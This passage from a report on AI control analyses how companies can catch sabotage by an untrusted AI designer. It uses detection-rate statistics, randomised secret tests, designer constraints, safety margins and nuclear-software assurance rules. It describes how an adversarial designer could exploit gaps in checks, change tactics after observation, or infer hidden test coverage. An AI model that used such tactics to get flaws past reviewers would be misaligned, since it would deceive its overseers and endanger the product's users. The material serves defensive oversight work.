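A trial with many planted flaws makes flags look more reliable than they would be in ordinary work. In the bracket trial, 56 of the 76 flagged drawings really had something wrong with them, a precision of 74%. But suppose that a company reviews 1,000 designs and only one is sabotaged. If the reviewers still detect 60% of planted flaws and raise false alarms on 5% of sound designs, they will flag about 50 of the 999 sound ones. The chance that a flagged design is sabotaged is

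0.6 / (0.6 + 999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.2%.

Honest errors would add flags and further lower the share caused by planted flaws. Improving the detection rate barely raises that share, because nearly all flags come from sound designs.

| Change to the check | Chance of flagging the sabotaged design | False flags | Chance that a flagged design is sabotaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50 | 1.2% |
| Detects every planted flaw | 100% | 50 | 2.0% |
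| False alarms fall to 0.5% | 60% | 5 | 11% |
| Two independent checks must both flag it | 36% | 2.5 | 13% |

If the company acted only when two checks agreed, it would let the sabotaged design through 64% of the time (last row). Checks that share data or tools would also tend to raise false alarms on the same designs, so requiring agreement would improve precision less than the table suggests.

The same problem affects the circuit detectors. Four in five of the circuits used to test *TrojanLoC* were malicious. If it found 99% of the trojans and 99% of its flags were correct, it must have flagged roughly 4% of the clean circuits. Those mistakes barely affect its score on that test set, but if only one circuit in 1,000 contained a trojan, about 2% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates.

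A check with low precision can still be useful if the company treats a flag as a reason to look again and not as an accusation. Suppose an engineer responds to each flag by working out the safe radius independently and comparing it with the drawing. At 20 minutes per bracket, 51 flagged designs would take about 17 hours, which is little time for a set of 1,000 designs. The 40% chance that the reviewers never flag the sabotaged design is a larger worry, because the engineer then has no reason to look at it.

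### Flaws with no measured detection rate

None of these trials planted a harmful tolerance stack, a fatigue-prone shape, a substituted material or a specification loophole, so they provide no detection rate for these four of the five kinds of mechanical flaw. Some industries may have run trials with these flaws without publishing them.

| Kind of flaw | Closest measurement | What it leaves out |
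|---|---|---|
| Tolerance stack | None | Whether reviewers notice that permitted variations add up badly |
| Fatigue-critical geometry | Crack inspection and hidden cavities | Whether reviewers notice a harmful shape before a crack exists |
| Material substitution | None | Whether reviewers question a plausible but unsuitable alloy |
| Hidden trigger | Trojans in chips and circuit code | Triggers in the software of ordinary products, such as the fan's controller |
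| Specification loophole | None | Whether reviewers notice a missing or wrong requirement |

The results for chips can't fill these gaps, because a bad alloy or a missing requirement adds nothing for a detector to find. Trained people who know sabotage is possible may also do badly. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (November 2026) that human auditors fully identified the sabotage in only 17% of cases.

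A company could measure the missing detection rates itself, but this would take a lot of work. To support a 90% detection rate for each of the four kinds of flaw, it would need to plant at least 116 flaws, and reviewers would have to find them all. If one design in 20 carries a flaw, the reviewers would have to examine 2,320 designs. At an hour each, that is more than a year's work for one engineer. Supporting an 80% rate instead would take 56 flaws and 1,120 designs.

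Specification loopholes may be the easiest of the four to start with, because the organiser doesn't need to design a new part. They can delete the line about 1.2 million fills from the compressed-air tank's corrected specification and give it to reviewers along with some complete specifications. A reviewer who asks how often the factory will fill the tank has found the omission. If the first five reviewers all ask, that supports a detection rate of at least 50% for this omission.

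## Does some attack always survive?

Even if a company measured all the missing detection rates, it would face a general argument that testing and review cannot keep out a determined saboteur. The argument has four steps:

1. Any set of checks that a company can afford leaves some conditions and properties unexamined.
2. A capable designer can learn or guess which ones.
3. The designer can put a flaw there while the design still looks reasonable.
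4. The flaw will do serious harm in service.

If all four are true, some harmful flaw survives. A company can block the attack on a product by making any one of them false for that product.

The first step is true of almost everything engineers build. According to a commentary on the defence website War on the Rocks, nobody can check every line of code and every possible combination of states in nuclear weapons software. A simple fan controller without memory is a rare exception, because a laboratory can test it exhaustively. The motor bracket can't be tested that way, since temperature, load and humidity vary continuously and many tests destroy the metal being tested. But gaps in the checks do limited damage when mistakes are accidental, because few of those mistakes happen to fall into them.

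### Average and worst-case escape

An invented example shows how much an adversary gains by choosing the kinds of flaw that checks miss most often. Suppose a company's honest errors fall into four classes, and its checks miss a different share of each.

| Class | Share of honest errors | Share of the class that escapes | Escapes as a share of all honest errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
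| B | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| C | 9% | 10% | 0.9% |
| D | 1% | 60% | 0.6% |

Overall, 3.2% of honest errors escape detection. An adversary who knows these figures will always choose class D and get a flaw through 60% of the time, almost 19 times as often. The company's best investment therefore depends on whether it wants to reduce the escape rate for honest errors or for deliberate flaws.

| Improvement | Honest errors that escape | Adversary's flaws that escape |
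|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 60% |
| Halve the misses in class B | 2.7% | 60% |
| Halve the misses in class D | 2.9% | 30% |
| Halve the misses in class D three times | 2.7% | 10%, now in class C |

A quality manager would sensibly start by improving the check for class B flaws, but that does nothing to stop the adversary. After three rounds of improving the class D check, only 7.5% of class D flaws escape, so the adversary switches to class C and the company has to improve that check next.

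Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, reached a similar result for guarding sites with a limited budget. The best policy against chance events is to spend where the money has the most impact, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread the money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally. Their model assumes that the effect of spending is linear, which is only roughly true of engineering checks.

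The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had spent its testing budget much as the quality manager would. Daly and Krisher (2015), in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*, report that the agency had road-tested heavy trucks but not diesel cars. Christopher Grundler, who ran its transport office, said trucks were "where the emissions are", while diesel cars produced far less than 1% of the pollution from vehicles. This was a reasonable way to look for accidental excess emissions, but it meant that Volkswagen's cars only had to pass a laboratory test.

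The 60% figure applies to an adversary who knows where the checks are weak. One who picked a class at random would succeed 19% of the time, and one who imitated the usual mix of honest errors would succeed only 3.2% of the time. The company may not know its own weak points either. Out of 1,000 honest errors, ten would be in class D. The company's records would show only four of those among the 968 errors caught, so the class would look trivial until the six that were missed caused trouble in service.

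### Tests the designer can't predict

A designer can often learn what the checks leave out by reading the published test standard, and an AI model has probably read many such standards. Weak tests can also stay in use for a long time. Grundler told European lawmakers in 2016 that Europe's emissions test had been widely acknowledged as inadequate since the 1990s, according to Fortune (2016).

One remedy is for the company to choose some tests at random after it freezes the design. Suppose a laboratory has 40 possible tests and can run only ten. If it always runs the same ten, a flaw that shows up in only one of the other 30 is certain to pass. If it draws the ten at random, that flaw passes 75% of the time. This is a small gain for a single design, but an adversary who planted such a flaw in each of five designs would get all five through only 24% of the time. If the company caught one of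 the flaws and recognised it as possible sabotage, it could recheck the designer's other work.

A random draw of tests doesn't have to give every test the same chance. *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) models a chip manufacturer that inserts one of four types of trojan, which do 1, 2, 4 or 12 units of damage. The buyer can test for only two types at a time but always finds a trojan it tests for, and the manufacturer then pays a fine. The solution gives each side a set of probabilities for its choices, and neither side can do better by changing only its own.

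With a fine of 8 units, the buyer should test for the most damaging type of trojan about 71% of the time and for the mildest about 35%. It should never ignore any type. The manufacturer does best by choosing the mildest trojan most often, about 32% of the time. Saad and colleagues chose the damage figures for illustration, and real tests are less reliable than theirs.

In this model, the buyer gains about 2.2 units on average when the fine is 8 units, but with no fine it would lose 1.2 units even if it chose its tests as well as possible. It is unclear what would replace the fine for an AI designer, which has no money or career to lose. The threat of losing access to design work might deter an AI with long-term aims, but a company shouldn't count on that.

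It is safer to base the probabilities on how much harm each flaw could do than on the flaws a designer has produced so far. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (2024), a paper on trojan detection, points out a weakness in an earlier model in which the defender first studies the attacker's behaviour. The attacker can "play dumb" during that phase and change tactics later.

EPA began using unpredictable tests within days of accusing Volkswagen. EPA (2015) wrote to manufacturers that, in addition to the standard tests, it might test any vehicle under conditions that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal operation and use". Grundler refused to describe the new tests, saying "They don't need to know" (Cook, 2015, *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*). Popular Science's *EPA Has ‘Long List’ Of Questions About New VW Software* quotes an official who promised an "unpredictable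 EPA" and many more spot checks on cars from private owners and rental fleets. A manufacturer has little chance to prepare such cars for a test.

EPA told manufacturers what range of conditions to expect but not which ones it would test. A company can do the same by telling the designer that the bracket must work from −20 to 60 °C and keeping the test temperatures secret. If it kept the range secret too, honest designers would fail for not meeting requirements they were never given.

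EPA warned manufacturers that the extra tests might delay approval. Withholding tests also makes an honest AI designer less effective. GPT-6 Astra, for example, produced far fewer working FunCADBench mechanisms when it had to devise its own tests. A company can give the AI one set of tests to work with and keep a second set for the final check. Only people should see the results of the second set, since the AI could use them to work out what the tests cover.

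A random draw can only select tests that are on the list, so the laboratory will never draw a salt test if nobody has listed one.

### Less freedom for the designer

A flaw is harder to disguise when the designer has few choices. Suppose the company allows three plate thicknesses, two corner radii and two alloys for all its motor brackets. It can then test all 12 possible brackets to failure and publish a table of the loads they can carry. An adversarial designer could still pick a bracket that is too weak for the motor, but a reviewer could catch this by checking the table.

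Standard parts are often heavier than parts made for a specific job, and using them gives up much of what an AI designer can offer. The agent that improved the magnesium stent would have had almost nothing to do if it had been limited to a catalogue of 12 stents. A company could use the catalogue for ordinary parts and allow the AI more freedom only where the benefit justifies the extra checking.

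People who change a design later can remove a flaw that nobody has noticed. A manufacturing engineer might enlarge the radius of every inside corner to at least 3 mm unless the designer shows in writing why it has to be smaller. This would correct the bracket's 1 mm radius whether it was sabotage or a typing error. But a designer who knows the rule can choose a flaw that it doesn't affect. Every late change can also introduce a new mistake, so the company has to repeat some of its tests and record what changed. General Motors failed to keep such a record for its ignition switch.

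Having a second engineer produce an independent design gives the saboteur even less control. If both designs pass, the company can pick one at random to build. If one of the two designers is hostile, a flaw that gets past every check then reaches production only half the time. Two copies of the same AI model don't count as two designers, because both might plant a flaw.

This roughly doubles the cost of design. It is affordable for a bracket but rarely for a whole aircraft or processor, so a company would probably limit it to parts whose failure could injure someone. It also doesn't protect against a requirement missing from the specification, since both engineers work from the same text.

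### Flaws that survive but do little harm

A company can also accept that some flaws will get through and design the product so that they do less harm. The simplest way is to add margin. Making the bracket's plate 7 mm thick instead of 5 mm adds 40% to its weight but nearly halves the bending stress. If life falls with the fifth power of stress, the thicker plate lasts about 29 times as long. A tight corner that raises the peak stress by a fifth would cut this to about 12 times the life of the original design without the flaw, so the bracket would be safe from that flaw even if nobody found it.

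Making parts thicker would not stop a controller from shutting down on a particular date, or a badly chosen alloy from cracking in salty air. A separate steel strap would still catch a motor if its bracket broke, as long as the bracket's designer was not involved with the strap.

With a *staged release*, the company sells a few units first and waits before selling the rest. Suppose it installs 100 fans a year before the other 9,900. A flaw that acts within the first year affects only 1% of the fans. If the flaw takes three years to act, it appears in the first 100 a year before the others, which leaves time for a recall. The early fans give no warning of a flaw triggered on a calendar date, because it acts in all the fans at once. A small first batch can also miss a flaw that affects few units. If 1% of fans have the flaw, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 do.

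Monitoring in service helps only if somebody acts on the results. According to Daly and Krisher, EPA and California confronted Volkswagen with the road measurements in May 2014. The company recalled cars late that year, but EPA says the recall achieved little. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. A company that relies on monitoring should therefore give someone outside the project the power to stop sales.

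Some products can use few of these protections. A rocket can't carry much extra metal, a bridge is usually the only one of its kind, and an airbag works only once, so sensors can't show in advance how it will perform. The fairing joint on the Taurus XL had several of these problems. Extra weight would have reduced the payload, the joint had to work the first time, and each launch risked an expensive satellite. The pessimistic argument is strongest for products like this. If a company can neither limit the harm from a part's failure nor check the part independently, it should not let an untrusted AI design it.

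### Programmes that assume a hostile insider

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case because their owners cannot learn from everyday use whether the weapons would work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American stockpile, runs a programme called Nuclear Enterprise Assurance to "prevent, detect, or mitigate" threats to the weapons and to the facilities and tools behind them (NNSA, 2026). These threats include sabotage meant to make the weapons less reliable. The programme covers a weapon's whole life, from design to retirement. The word "mitigate" suggests that NNSA does not expect to find every flaw.

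The work has been expensive and incomplete. NNSA asked Congress for $48.9 million in the 2023 financial year for a new subprogramme against subversion, according to HSToday. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that NNSA had no overall plan for the cybersecurity of its operational technology, the physical systems used to design, build and test weapon components. The office also found that NNSA had no strategy for cyber risks specific to the weapons' own information technology. NNSA's 2026 strategy covers both areas over ten years.

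Detailed rules for one part of this work are public. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) distinguishes an ordinary independent check, which assumes that any faults are accidental, from a stricter one that looks for deliberate faults. Under the stricter check:

- The checkers belong to a different company or government organisation from the developers, with separate management and funding.
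- They write their own tests to look for sabotage and do not share their methods with the developers.
- They obtain their tools from the original suppliers wherever possible.
- They should rebuild the software from its source code and compare the result, bit by bit, with what the developers delivered.
- They protect the check itself against sabotage.
- Former checkers cannot join the development team for at least three years.

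The checkers also have to confirm that the software performs its authorised functions "and nothing else", which is much harder than confirming that the required functions work. The manual therefore calls for source code that auditors can easily read, including code that a program generated. A company that uses AI to write control software could adopt the same rule.

The Air Force manual exempts some software for supporting facilities from these checks, for example if a failure could not affect nuclear safety. The rules may have changed, since Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) reported that a new version was due later that year.

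Other rules prevent any one person from acting alone. A U.S. Air Force instruction requires each organisation to identify "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must be certified under a programme that assesses personal reliability. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* lists the two-person rule among the measures that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. A design office could similarly require two people to approve any change to a critical drawing.

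These documents describe what the government requires but do not show how often the checks find sabotage. Few companies could pay a separate organisation to check every product, but several of the rules are cheap to follow. A small firm can keep its final tests secret from the designer and compare the file at the factory with the approved one.

### The five kinds of flaw compared

A company needs to know which attacks are still possible after it has applied the best check for each kind of flaw. It can't add up the benefits of its defences as if an adversary would choose flaws at random. If extra margin makes tight corners harmless, the adversary will use a different flaw.

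| Kind of flaw | What it needs in order to pass | Check that ends it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance stack | Nobody calculates the combined variation, and the prototypes happen to fit | A worst-case calculation by someone else, and prototypes built at the tolerance limits | Gaps missing from the list of critical ones, and products too expensive to build to worst-case tolerances |
| Fatigue-critical geometry | Strength tests with few load cycles, or load figures that are too low | Repeated-load tests on new production parts, using independently measured loads | Places that nobody listed for analysis, and parts with no room for margin or a backup |
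| Material substitution | Reviewers accept a plausible alloy, and inspectors check only that it matches the order | An approved-material list, with a test for each way the part could fail | Slow ageing that no quick test reproduces |
| Hidden trigger | An input, clock or memory that can detect a condition the tests don't include | Removal of unnecessary inputs and memory, or exhaustive tests of simple logic | Products that need complex software |
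| Specification loophole | A requirement that is missing or wrong | No single check, though hazard analysis and measurements of real use remove many | Anything that nobody thought to require |

Tolerance stacks should worry a careful company least, because a reviewer can find most of them with a short calculation. Fatigue-prone shapes and unsuitable materials take more time and money to rule out, but engineers know which tests to run. Where weight and cost allow, they can also make many of these flaws harmless by adding enough margin or a backup part.

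Whether a hidden trigger survives depends mostly on how complex the product is. In a car or train with a lot of software, at least one possible trigger would probably survive any set of checks the company could afford, so the company has to limit what the software can do if it misbehaves.

Specification loopholes are the most likely flaws to survive in any kind of product. Most checks compare the design with something written down, and no one can write down a requirement they haven't thought of. The best remaining protection is to release the product in stages and monitor it in service. If some of the first ventilation units are installed near the sea, monitoring will reveal corrosion on their brackets even though the specification doesn't mention salt.
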